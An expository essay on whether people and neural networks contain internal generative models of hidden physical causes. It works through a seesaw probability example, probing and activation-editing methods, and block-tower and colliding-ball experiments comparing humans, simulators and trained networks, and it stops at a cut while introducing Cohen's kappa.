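# Whether neural networks contain internal generative models of hidden causes, and what tests can show

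## What an internal generative model is, and the ways to look for one

A generative model describes how hidden causes produce what an observer can see. Hidden causes, also called latent causes, are quantities that affect what happens but that nobody observes directly, such as the mass of a box or the position of a ball behind a screen. Many cognitive scientists believe that people have such models in their heads and run them to make sense of physical events.

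Artificial neural networks can now predict a great deal about physical scenes, games and texts, but researchers disagree about whether they contain internal generative models. The usual term is "world model", meaning a network's internal representation of the state of some domain and, in a stronger sense, of the rules by which that state changes. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who asserts that a large network learns a world model just by learning to predict the next word of text. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum is sceptical, and his *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that human minds start out with the capacity to build such models, whereas people who train networks on patterns in data can only hope that the models emerge.

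### From Craik to the game engine

The idea of a model in the head goes back to Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge. His book *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) proposed that thought predicts events in three steps: it translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a claim about the world. An engineer can use these steps to learn whether a bridge will bear a train before building it. Craik compared the mind to Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys on levers. The machine looks nothing like a tide, but its output follows the water level because it adds up oscillations of different frequencies, as the tide does. Craik said the machine and the sea share a "relation-structure", meaning that the model works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. A printed tide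 table might list the same heights, but it would not be a model in this sense. Craik offered this account as a hypothesis and conceded that any working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it models.

According to *Intuitive Physics*, an encyclopedia entry by Ullman (2026), psychologists who studied physical judgement in the 1970s and 1980s mostly didn't focus on simulation. Some looked for heuristics, simple rules that give right answers over a limited range of cases, such as judging an object's weight from the ratio of speeds before and after a collision. Others catalogued mistakes. For example, many people, including physics students, expect a ball that leaves a spiral tube to keep curving. Interest in simulation returned in the early 2010s, with a new comparison between the mind and a game engine, the software that moves objects around in a video game (Ullman,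 Spelke and colleagues, 2017, *Mind Games*). A game engine keeps a list of objects with properties such as position, speed and mass, and updates the whole list one short time step at a time. It also takes shortcuts, because the results only have to look right for a second or two. It may draw a plain box around a complicated shape to detect collisions, and it leaves resting objects out of the calculation until something hits them.

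The hypothesis that people judge physical scenes with something of this sort goes by the name of the intuitive physics engine. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, write it as

s(t+1) ~ Φ(s(t))

Here s is the state of the scene, including latent properties such as mass and friction, Φ is the engine, and ~ means that the next state is drawn from a range of possibilities. The engine is noisy because an observer never sees positions and speeds exactly and because small disturbances accumulate during the simulation, so it produces a range of possible futures. Much of the evidence for this account comes from experiments with block towers and colliding balls. The rival explanation is that observers rely on heuristics such as "If it's tall, it'll fall". Ullman reports no strong consensus on which is right, and some researchers now combine the two.

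Phillip Wolff's force theory of causation, like the game engine account, treats understanding a cause as re-enacting the process that links it to its effect. In *Causal reasoning with forces*, Wolff and Barbey (2015) argue that people judge causes by picturing the forces on a "patient", the thing acted upon, and asking whether it moves towards some end state. In their example, the patient is a motorboat near a buoy, with a bank of fans blowing on it. If the boat motors away from the buoy and the fans blow it back, the fans *cause* it to reach the buoy. If the boat is already heading there and the fans push it along, they *help*. If the boat is heading there and the fans blow it off course, they *prevent* it from arriving. People add up these forces only roughly, and often get their sizes wrong. As Smith and colleagues point out, causal judgements in the force theory depend only on what actually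 happened, while in the game engine account they also depend on what would have happened without the cause.

### A seesaw with two boxes

An example helps define the terms precisely. Two closed boxes sit at the ends of a seesaw, which someone holds level and then lets go. Either the boxes have equal masses or the left one is heavier, and an observer gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Letting go also gives the beam a small random jolt. The masses and the jolt together determine a direction, which is left with probability 0.5 if the masses are equal and 0.9 if the left box is heavier. The beam then turns in that direction unless something blocks it.

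The masses are the latent cause and the tipping is the observation. *Forward prediction* predicts the observation from the cause. Before the first release, the chance of tipping left is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7.

*Inference* goes the other way. Once the beam has tipped left, Bayes' rule weighs each possible cause by how probable it made that outcome:

P(left heavier | tips left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

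The observer's confidence that the left box is heavier has risen from 0.5 to about 0.64. The observer uses this new belief to make the next forward prediction. If the same boxes go back on the seesaw, the chance of another tip to the left is about 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 0.76.

An *intervention in the world* changes part of the process itself. Suppose that before the second release someone slides a prop under the left end, just high enough to hold the beam level. The prop changes only the last step, because the left end can no longer go down. The masses are the same, so the figure of 0.64 still holds, and the masses and the jolt still push the beam in the same direction. The model therefore gives a 0.76 chance that the left end stays resting on the prop, a 0.24 chance that the beam tips right, and no chance that it tips left. The observer can predict this without ever having seen a propped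 seesaw, as long as they know that solid things block one another.

A system could instead learn a direct link between appearance and tipping, such as that boxes that look like these have tipped left 70 percent of the time. For a first release, this link predicts exactly as well as the model does. When the prop is added, the link still gives 70 percent if the prop is not among the features it uses. If the prop is among them, there are no past cases from which to estimate its effect. Training on propped seesaws would fix this, but only for props. The probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 would not have been enough on their own either, because they contain no information about props. The model's structure helps because it has separate parts for mass, turning force and movement, and an intervention can change one without changing the others.

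A *counterfactual* concerns how a particular past event would have gone if something had been different. Suppose the beam tipped left and the left box turned out to be heavier. To judge whether the beam would have tipped left with equal boxes, the observer keeps the jolt from that occasion and changes only the masses. Each jolt has a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely and low scores pushing left. The beam tips left when the score is below 0.5 if the boxes are equal, and below 0.9 if the left box is heavier. Since the beam tipped left, the score was below 0.9, and the chance that it was also below 0.5 is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. For a fresh release of equal boxes, the chance of tipping left would be 0.5, because there would be no observed tip to provide evidence about the jolt. In the account that Smith and colleagues describe, something counts as a cause to the extent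 that the outcome would probably have been different without it. For the extra mass on the left, that probability is about 0.44.

### Represented, used, run forward

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called its *activation*. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit the training data. After that, the weights normally stay the same, while the activations change with every input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the interior of networks, notes that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Nobody decides in advance what a given unit will stand for.

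Suppose a network receives a video of one release of the seesaw and outputs the probability that the same boxes will tip left next time. The best possible outputs are 0.76 after a tip to the left and 0.57 after a tip to the right. A network that inferred the masses and one that used a two-line rule turning "left" into 0.76 and "right" into 0.57 would both produce these numbers. A *behavioural test*, which records only inputs and outputs, cannot distinguish these two networks on such videos. The problem also arises in practice. Mitchell describes a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions that had learned to use rulers as a cue, because photographs of malignant lesions in its training data were more likely to include one.

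People often treat three questions about such a network as one: whether it represents the latent cause, whether it uses that representation, and whether the representation is part of a model that can be run forward.

Representation in the weakest sense requires only that some internal state carry information about the cause. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but in a form that needs a lot of further processing. Researchers therefore tend to ask whether the information is easy to extract. Their standard tool is the *probe*, a small predictor trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For the seesaw, a researcher would show the network thousands of videos, record the activations together with the true masses, train the probe on most of these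 pairs, and test how accurately it recovers the masses in the rest.

The probe is usually a plain weighted sum, since a more powerful one might learn the task by itself. Even so, its accuracy can mislead. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a comparison by Voita and Titov in which probes scored 97.5 percent on a real task and 91.9 percent on a control task with arbitrary labels. The tasks differed far more on a measure of how much effort the probe needed, which was 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that restricting the probe may also hide information that is present but hard to extract.

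When a cause is latent, a probe may detect evidence of the cause rather than the cause itself. A probe that detected only the direction of the first tip would identify the right masses 70 percent of the time, which is the best any system could do from a single release. We would therefore expect a score of 70 percent even if the network had only recorded the tip. One remedy is to vary the evidence, for instance by training the probe on seesaw videos and testing it on videos in which the boxes sink into cushions. If the probe still works, it is detecting something much closer to mass.

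Even then the information may have no effect on what the network does. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has made use part of the definition: by the criteria that *Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, a pattern of activations must carry information about a property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. The test for use is an *activation edit*. A researcher changes the activations partway through the computation and observes whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In the simplest version,

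h′ = h + αv

where h is the list of activations in one layer, v is a direction that the researcher associates with "left box heavier", and α sets the strength of the push. The direction may come from the weights of a probe, or from the average difference in activations between the two cases.

In the seesaw network, an edit towards "left box heavier" should raise the predicted chance that the seesaw tips left towards 0.9. If the network can also handle a second release with the boxes swapped, the same edit should lower the predicted chance of tipping left in that release towards 0.1. An edit that raised both chances would look more like a direct change to the output "left" than a change in the represented mass.

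Probes and edits can give different results in practice. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a network's activations and measured the damage to its performance. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, they found that a probe's success did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes of BAGEL, a model that handles both images and text, were informative at the layer of interest, but edits there had no effect specific to spatial tasks. Barez and colleagues warn that even a successful edit may disturb several features at once, or work through a route that the network does not ordinarily use. They treat such an edit as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of how the network computes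 its answer.

A network could represent the masses, and use them, without being able to step a scene through time. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, distinguish representing a state from running it forward, and their formal criteria cover only the representation. Mitchell borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. But only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun's mass rose by five percent. A model of latent causes therefore has to respond when the causes change, which the orrery can't do even though it runs forward. The intermediate steps matter too. Ullman points out that a program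 can rotate an object by swapping the rows and columns of a matrix, and get the right final position, although none of the intermediate matrices corresponds to the object partway round.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on three AI systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. Each has a component trained to predict the system's next internal state from the current one and an action. On simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, the researchers repeatedly fed this component its own predictions and compared the results with the internal states the system computed from what really happened. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the systems worked from camera images of the cart and pole, the predictions of all three departed from the true motion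 within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Yet probes read positions accurately from the same internal states, with errors mostly between 0 and 7 percent of those of a control probe trained on shuffled data. Errors for velocities were larger, at 3 to 22 percent of the control's.

The researchers also built an artificial case in which the internal state was perfect and only the predicted changes were noisy. The probes scored perfectly throughout, while forward prediction and reward both got worse. A good probe result therefore can't replace a test of the dynamics. Such a test was easier here because the designers had built a component for prediction and knew where it was. In an ordinary network, a researcher would first have to find one.

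Where nobody can find one, behaviour under changed conditions is often the best evidence available. An *out-of-distribution test* uses cases outside the range of the training data, such as the prop or the swapped boxes. After one tip to the left, the right output for swapped boxes is 0.24. The two-line rule would get this wrong, but a three-line rule that subtracts the answer from 1 after a swap would get it right. Each new kind of change makes it harder for a collection of heuristics to produce the right outputs, but never quite rules one out.

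Researchers can also observe how a network answers new cases after *fine-tuning*, which changes the weights of an already trained network by training it further on a new and usually smaller dataset. One could fine-tune the seesaw network on a few hundred examples of which box is harder to lift, too few to determine a single rule, and see which rule it adopts. A network that already represents mass might be expected to use it in the new task, while one that doesn't might rely on the size of the boxes. A tendency to favour one rule over another is called an *inductive bias*. *Probe with Participation Trophies* distinguishes probing, which tests what one can recover from a network's representations, from further training, which tests what performance the network can reach. Fine-tuning results can mislead, because the training may create an ability that was not there before, and a network that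 does represent mass may still learn the new task by some easier route.

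## Block towers and colliding balls: whether people simulate

The best-known evidence that people simulate physical events comes from their judgments about towers of toy blocks. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, showed people pictures of unsteady towers, asked what would happen to them, and compared the answers with those of a computer model of the intuitive physics engine. Other researchers have since used similar towers to argue against simulation, because neural networks with no built-in physics can also learn to judge them.

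### How the model judges a tower

The model starts from a noisy guess about the scene. It takes the true position of each block and shifts it by a random amount of typical size σ. An existing physics program, the Open Dynamics Engine, then moves this slightly wrong tower forward in short time steps, applying gravity, friction and collisions. The model also adds a small random push of strength φ, which stands for a breeze or a knock that the observer can't rule out. It repeats all this from a fresh guess each time and averages the outcomes:

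J = (1/N) × [q(s₁) + q(s₂) + … + q(s_N)]

J is the judgement, N is the number of runs, and s₁ to s_N are the final states of those runs. The function q turns a final state into a number that answers the question. For "Will this tower fall?", q is the proportion of blocks that fell.

Suppose the model runs a tower of ten blocks six times. The tower stands in two runs and falls in four, losing ten, eight, seven and five blocks. The model's judgement of how much of the tower will fall is then (0 + 0 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 6, or 0.5. If the question were whether any blocks will fall, q would be 1 for each of the four collapses, and the judgement would be 4/6, or about 0.67. To predict which way the tower will fall, the model averages the final positions of the fallen blocks. It can answer each new question from the same six runs by changing q.

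### Five tasks and an illusion

In the first task, 13 people rated how likely each of 60 ten-block towers was to fall, on a scale from 1 to 7. They saw every tower six times. The model matched their average ratings best when σ was a fifth of a block's shorter side and φ was about as strong as a light tap. In the second task, people turned a line to show which way a tower would fall. For 89 percent of the towers, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's.

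The third and fourth tasks repeated these questions with some blocks ten times as heavy as others, distinguished by colour. The researchers built pairs of towers with identical shapes but different arrangements of heavy and light blocks, so a model that ignored mass would give the same answer for both. In the fifth task, people imagined someone bumping a table hard enough to knock blocks off it, and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would land on the floor. Some tables had obstacles along their edges, and in one version an arrow showed the direction of the bump.

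The table below gives the correlation between the model's answers and people's average answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. The last column gives the correlation after the researchers removed one part of the model.

| Task | Full model | With one part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Will it fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no noise) |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no noise) |
| Will it fall? (heavy and light blocks) | 0.80 | 0.63 (all masses equal) |
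| Which way? (heavy and light blocks) | 0.78 | 0.41 (all masses equal) |
| Which colour falls off? (direction of bump unknown) | 0.89 | 0.68 (no obstacles) |
| Which colour falls off? (direction of bump shown) | 0.86 | 0.64 (no obstacles) |

The last column matters more than the middle one because many models could reach a high correlation on one task. Each piece of physical information improved the fit when people had a reason to use it, except the direction of the bump. Ignoring that lowered the correlation only from 0.86 to 0.82, which could easily be chance. The researchers also adjusted the model little between tasks, keeping the σ from the first task throughout and changing φ only for the bumped tables. The mass ratio they fitted was 8, but the true ratio of 10 worked almost as well.

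The noise also explains an illusion. One tower was delicately balanced and would have stood, but people rated it among the least stable in the set. The model made the same mistake, because nearly every small shift of the blocks knocks such a tower over. An example with invented numbers shows why the error goes mostly in one direction. Suppose a tower has three joints between blocks, and each good joint stays good under noise with probability 0.8. A stable tower will then stand in a simulation run with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If one joint is bad and noise corrects it with probability 0.2, the tower will stand with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.13. Noise therefore makes many stable towers look unstable, but rarely the reverse.

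People probably run only a few simulations for each judgement. An average over fewer runs varies more from one occasion to the next. Battaglia and colleagues used how much people's answers changed when they saw the same tower again to estimate that each judgement drew on roughly three to seven runs.

They also tested a rival model that used no physics, only combinations of features such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. It predicted people's answers less well in every task, even in a follow-up where all the towers had the same height. This result is evidence against the features the researchers tried, but it can't rule out a better set, and they accept that people may use visual features in some situations. Their simulation also had an advantage over people, because the main version received the true positions of the blocks before adding noise to them.

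### What would have happened without the first ball

The physics engine account makes causal judgements depend on what would have happened without the cause, unlike the force theory of Wolff and Barbey. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and ball B rolls through a gate. If B misses the gate in five of six imagined runs without A, then A probably caused B to go through, but if B goes through in all six, it would have done so anyway.

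Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other with pairs of clips. The balls moved identically in both clips, but a difference elsewhere in the scene, such as an obstacle in ball B's original path, changed what would have happened without ball A. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's average agreement that A had prevented B from going through the gate was about 90 for one clip and 9 for its partner. In another pair, average agreement that A had caused B to go through was about 87 for one clip and 19 for the other. A theory based only on the actual collision can't explain such differences.

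People might still have worked out what would have happened without ball A only afterwards, when they heard the question. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Eye-tracking causality* by recording where people looked while the balls were still moving. They used 18 videos, according to MIT News. People who knew they would have to judge whether A caused or prevented the outcome often looked ahead along the path B would have taken without A. People who only had to report whether B went through the gate rarely did so. Consistent with this, people gave stronger causal ratings when they were more certain that the outcome would have been different without A.

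This is some of the best evidence that people simulate, because it concerns how they reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Nobody told the participants to imagine the missing collision. But the eye movements show only that people extended B's path, which was often close to a straight line. They could have done that with a simple geometric rule, without knowing anything about mass or friction, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people think counterfactually than that they run a full physics engine.

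Stacked blocks pose a harder version of the question because removing one can set off a chain of movements. *Human causal perception in a cube-stacking task* (2025) reports experiments in which people judged what would happen to a stack if one block were removed. A counterfactual simulation model gave answers similar to the participants' combined answers, while a statistical model without simulation did not capture them well.

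### Networks that learn towers from examples

A person could also judge towers from memory. Smith and colleagues point out that a weighted average of only 50 remembered collisions can match human performance on a simple problem, such as deciding which of two colliding objects is heavier. They doubt that this would work for towers, because blocks can stand in so many arrangements that most new towers resemble nothing in memory. But a neural network can learn visual patterns that tend to go with falling, and combine them to judge arrangements that were not in its training data, without storing whole towers.

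Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) tested this possibility in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*. They used a game engine to produce 180,000 short simulations of towers of two, three or four blocks, half of them stable. They trained convolutional networks, which look for the same small visual patterns all over an image, to predict from the first picture whether the tower would fall. One of these networks, PhysNet, also predicted where each block would be up to four seconds later. For a second test, the researchers stacked painted wooden cubes, steadied each tower with a pole, and filmed what happened when they pulled the pole away.

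PhysNet was right about 89.1 percent of the computer-generated towers and 66.7 percent of the real ones. Ten people judged the same kinds of pictures after 50 practice examples with feedback. The network was more accurate than the best of them on the computer-generated towers and about as accurate as the group on the real ones. Its confidence also correlated with people's answers, at 0.69 on the computer-generated towers and 0.45 on the real ones. Both were slightly higher than the correlation between people's answers and the truth. The network had therefore learned to respond to something that people also respond to, without a physics engine other than any it had learned.

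Two further results suggest that PhysNet didn't just memorise towers. When the researchers covered parts of a picture with a grey patch, the prediction changed most if the patch hid an unstable joint or a block holding the tower up. When they left all four-block towers out of training, the network still classified 77.3 percent of them correctly, against 84.7 percent for the version trained on them. Lerer and colleagues concluded that the network relied on local features, which seems right. But using local features doesn't require simulation, because a rule that checks for a joint where the upper block sticks out too far would also be sensitive to those patches and would carry over to taller towers.

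PhysNet's forecasts of where the blocks would go look more like simulation, but they are hard to interpret. Its predicted outlines overlapped with the true final outlines by 75.4 percent on average, while copying the outlines from the first picture would have scored 72.0 percent. The researchers consider this a poor measure. On a second measure, which takes the network's confidence into account, PhysNet beat simple baselines by a much clearer margin. But it produced the later positions directly from the first picture, and nobody tested whether any step inside it corresponded to a block in motion.

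Networks with the same high accuracy on the artificial towers could also differ greatly on the real ones. Googlenet scored 86.5 percent on the artificial towers whether or not it had first trained on ordinary photographs. On the real towers, it scored 69.0 percent with that training and 59.2 percent without it. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) adds that PhysNet needed 100,000 to 200,000 scenes to learn to answer a single question about a narrow range of towers, while people can answer many questions about scenes they have never seen.

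### Comparing the errors

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, compared people, the simulation model and trained networks on the same towers. This time the simulation model had to start from pictures. It searched for an arrangement of blocks that would produce the images, then ran 20 noisy simulations from that arrangement. The researchers trained two networks, the small LeNet and the larger AlexNet, on 200,000 pictures of four-block towers. They then tested the networks on new four-block towers and, with no further training, on towers of three and five blocks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

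| | Four blocks, stable | Four blocks, unstable | Three blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.0 | 92.9 | 76.5 | 59.0 |
| Simulation model | 40.7 | 99.0 | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| LeNet | 91.3 | 89.0 | 50.5 | 64.0 |
| AlexNet, after training on photographs | 94.5 | 94.7 | 51.0 | 78.5 |

People and the simulation model predicted that most of the stable towers would fall, while the networks were about equally accurate on stable and unstable towers. The researchers then made stable towers that looked increasingly precarious. People and the simulation model consistently predicted that the most precarious ones would fall, but LeNet still classified 93 percent of them correctly. When the networks were trained on only 1,000 pictures, their overall accuracy was close to people's, but they didn't share the human bias toward predicting that stable towers would fall, so the networks' greater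 practice doesn't fully explain the difference.

The number of blocks also affected the networks differently from people and the simulation model, which both did better with three blocks than with four and worse with five. The networks fell to chance on three blocks, even though a shorter tower is a simpler physical problem.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that human judgement involves a mental model of causes that the networks lacked. The evidence that people use such a model is good, but it is not independent of how the researchers fitted their simulation. They chose the amount of noise to match people's accuracy and pattern of answers, and this kind of noise almost automatically produces the bias against stable towers. The results with three and five blocks are more persuasive because the researchers kept the same noise settings, adjusting only the push for the tower's weight.

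Conwell and Alvarez (2018), in *Modeling the Intuitive Physics of Stability Judgments*, showed that the failure on three blocks was not general. They took VGG16, another network already trained on photographs, and trained it further on 100,000 pictures of three-block towers. It judged 91 percent of new three-block towers correctly and did only slightly worse on towers of two, four and five blocks. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.66, while one person's answers correlated with those of the other people at 0.76. The pictures were easier to read than the earlier ones, because the blocks were shifted in only one direction and the camera was directly in front. People also did much better on them, scoring between 82 and 87 percent.

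They also looked for visual features that could explain the answers. One was the distance, at each joint in a tower, between the centre of the lower block and the average centre of all the blocks above it. The largest of these distances predicted people's answers very well. Given a random tower that people called stable and a random one that they called unstable, it puts the two in the right order about 94 percent of the time. The average distance was the best predictor of the network's answers. The average is a worse guide to the physics than the largest distance, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

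Conwell and Alvarez take this as evidence that the task doesn't require an explicit physical model. They are right about the task, but the result is weaker evidence about whether people simulate. For towers of identical blocks, the largest distance determines whether the tower falls, so a noisy simulator's answers would also follow it closely. The two accounts predict different answers only when the blocks have different masses, or when the question is which way they will fall. Battaglia and colleagues had made both changes.

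Researchers have continued to look for visual features that explain stability judgements. According to *Human causal perception in a cube-stacking task*, Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) set out to show that geometric features are enough, and compared adults, children and several statistical models in four experiments. All the models had a weaker bias than people, in the opposite direction.

### Video networks and language models

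The tower-judging networks of 2016 learned to give a single answer from labelled pictures. A network that learns to predict whole videos might benefit more from a model of what the objects are doing. In *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023) trained a network of this kind on scenes with two blocks. It keeps an internal state, updates it at every time step, and produces the next frame from it. The researchers then compared its errors on physically possible and impossible endings, using four rules about support that infants acquire between about 3 and 12 months of age. The network came to make smaller errors on the possible endings for three of the four rules, but not in the infants' order. It did second best on the rule about the shape of the blocks, which children learn last, so a network can learn to predict falling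 blocks without learning about them as children do.

Access to the physical state seems to help networks. The benchmark *Physion* (2021) compared many networks with people on scenes of colliding, rolling and falling objects. The best match to human answers came from graph networks that received the physical state directly. These networks represent a scene as a set of linked parts. Networks that had only the video were far less accurate than people.

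Vision language models answer questions about images in words, so researchers can ask them about towers without training them specially for the task. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on 100 of Lerer's photographs of wooden towers. The five included OpenAI's GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, both several generations old by late 2026. These two named the colours of the blocks from top to bottom much better than the other three, but they were only slightly above chance at judging stability, and Claude's difference from chance was not statistically significant. People judged stability correctly about 66 percent of the time.

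The same researchers gave the models still pictures of Gerstenberg's colliding balls, with arrows for the paths, and asked how far they agreed that ball B would have gone through the gate without ball A. GPT-4V answered 100 every time. Fuyu, a much smaller model, came closest to people, but its answers accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in human answers, compared with about 70 percent for the average human answer. The models also had trouble reading the balls' directions from the arrows, so these results may reflect problems with vision as much as with physical reasoning.

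The same group later tested whether fine-tuning could fix this. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2-VL, an open model, on 10,000 pictures. One task was to say whether a tower would fall. The other was to say whether removing a red block from a pyramid would make other blocks fall. Models fine-tuned on towers of two to four blocks got between 68 and 83 percent of similar towers right, and stayed above their starting level on taller ones. But no model trained on only one task did well on the other. This is surprising, because in the smallest pyramid, asking about the red block amounts to asking whether a two-block tower will stand. Models trained on a mixture of both tasks did well on both, so they had enough capacity to learn them.

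A natural explanation is that the networks had only looked at blocks and never handled them. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested this with a newer model, Qwen3-VL. In one condition, the model proposed moves for a misplaced block and received a reward that depended on whether the resulting tower was stable. In the other, it learned from examples of the right move. Both kinds of training brought it close to perfect scores. After learning to move the top block of a tower, it scored 20 out of 20, but it scored about zero when the misplaced block was on the floor beside the tower and needed a larger sideways move. On photographs of real towers, the best version reached 60 percent, below the human average.

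The researchers also used probes to read the stability of a tower and the position of its top block from the model's internal activations. This worked even before any fine-tuning, when the model's own answers were much less accurate than the probes. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues explain part of this result by noting that, in these pictures, a few pixels along the centre line reveal whether the tower is stable. The probes may therefore have detected this simpler visual cue rather than a representation of balance. Without further tests, the probe results don't show that the model has knowledge it fails to use.

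One result points the other way. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL, did not transfer directly from moving the top block to judging stability. But a few steps of extra training on stability made it accurate, and it learned faster than a copy that had not been trained to move blocks. Some of what it learned from moving blocks was therefore useful for judging stability too.

These findings show that a model can score perfectly on one tower task and still fail a closely related one. But the models tested were of modest size. The largest in the 2026 study had 32 billion weights, and most of the training changed only a small set of added weights. How the much larger models of late 2026 would do remains unclear from these results.

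### The limits of simulation in people

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus also criticize the case for simulation in people, with arguments that don't rely on neural networks. They argue that simulation can explain at most a small part of human physical reasoning, because it is too weak in some respects and too strong in others.

The simulation account is too weak because people often reach conclusions without knowing enough to run a simulation. Someone who zips a set of keys into a bag and carries it home knows that the keys are still inside. A physics engine would need a definite shape for the bag, a position for every key and a path for the walk. It would have to repeat the calculation with many other values to establish that the keys always stay in. A person can reach the answer at once from the rule that things don't leave closed containers. As Zhang and colleagues note, Davis and Marcus also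 doubt that a brain could carry out so much computation.

Defenders of the physics engine accept part of this. Battaglia and colleagues found signs that people fall back on heuristics when a simulation would take too much time or precision. Smith and colleagues describe experiments in which people took longer to judge how the last gear in a chain would turn when the chain had more gears, as if they were turning each one in their minds. The pattern disappeared once people discovered a rule that made this unnecessary. So people can switch methods within a single task, and a theory of simulation also has to explain when they simulate.

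Davis and Marcus argue that the theory is too strong because people make large, systematic mistakes that an approximately correct physics engine wouldn't make. Smith and colleagues give the usual reply that most of these mistakes come from tasks that use abstract diagrams or ask people to explain physical principles, which may involve a separate, more rule-based kind of thinking. On this view, people should do better when a scene is realistic and moving.

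People often simulate physical events, but not always. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews the evidence on both sides. In one experiment, people walked in a straight line carrying a ball and tried to drop it on a target on the floor. The ball keeps moving forward as it falls, so they had to let go before reaching the target. About half let go directly above it and missed. This error is hard to attribute to a problem with diagrams, since participants performed the action themselves. Noise is also a poor explanation, because noise around a correct path would make people miss on both sides of the target.

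Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) found an error that is even harder for the theory to explain. They showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely a single event was, or how likely it was that this event and another would both occur. People consistently gave higher probabilities to the pair of events than to one of its members. But the pair can't be more likely, because each event happens whenever both do. The model that Battaglia and colleagues describe can't produce this error if people use the same simulations for both questions. If both events occur in three of six runs, the first event must occur in at least three. Adding noise to the blocks' positions doesn't change this.

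Bass and colleagues (2021) replied that people may simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant to the question. Suppose a ball is rolling towards a domino that stands next to a cup. Someone asked whether the cup will tip over may think only about the cup, which is standing still, and give a low probability. Someone asked whether the ball will hit the domino *and* the cup will tip over has to include all three objects, and can then see how the cup might fall. The second answer is higher because the question led to a different simulation. Bass and colleagues built a model of this process, and its predictions closely fitted people's answers in scenes that extended those of Ludwin-Peery and colleagues.

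The reply fits well with how game engines work, since they also leave resting objects out of the calculation. But if people can include or ignore any object, a researcher who sees an unexpected answer can often find some partial simulation that would have produced it. The theory stays testable only if researchers have a separate way to tell which objects people include, for example from where they look. The reply also doesn't easily explain the dropped ball, where the only object that matters is in the participant's own hand.

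Whether people simulate physical events is still disputed. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites experiments in which people seemed to rely on a learned and rather inflexible link between what they saw and how they moved. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* treats it as an open question whether, and how, the brain contains a physics engine.

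### What matching accuracy and matching errors show

Equal accuracy is weak evidence about how a system reaches its answers. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the noise in their simulation model, which contained a physics engine, it judged 94.2 percent of four-block towers correctly. AlexNet, after its training on photographs, reached 94.6 percent without a built-in physics engine. Accuracy can show that the pictures contain enough information for the task and that a certain kind of system can extract it.

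Unlike people, the networks rarely mistook a balanced tower for a falling one. This shows that they didn't judge towers as people do, but it doesn't show that they had no internal model, because a simulator with little noise would also rarely make that mistake. The networks' drop to chance on three blocks is better evidence that they had no such model, since a working simulator shouldn't fail on a shorter tower.

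Matching errors are more informative than matching accuracy, since there are many ways to be wrong. To measure them, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two observers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

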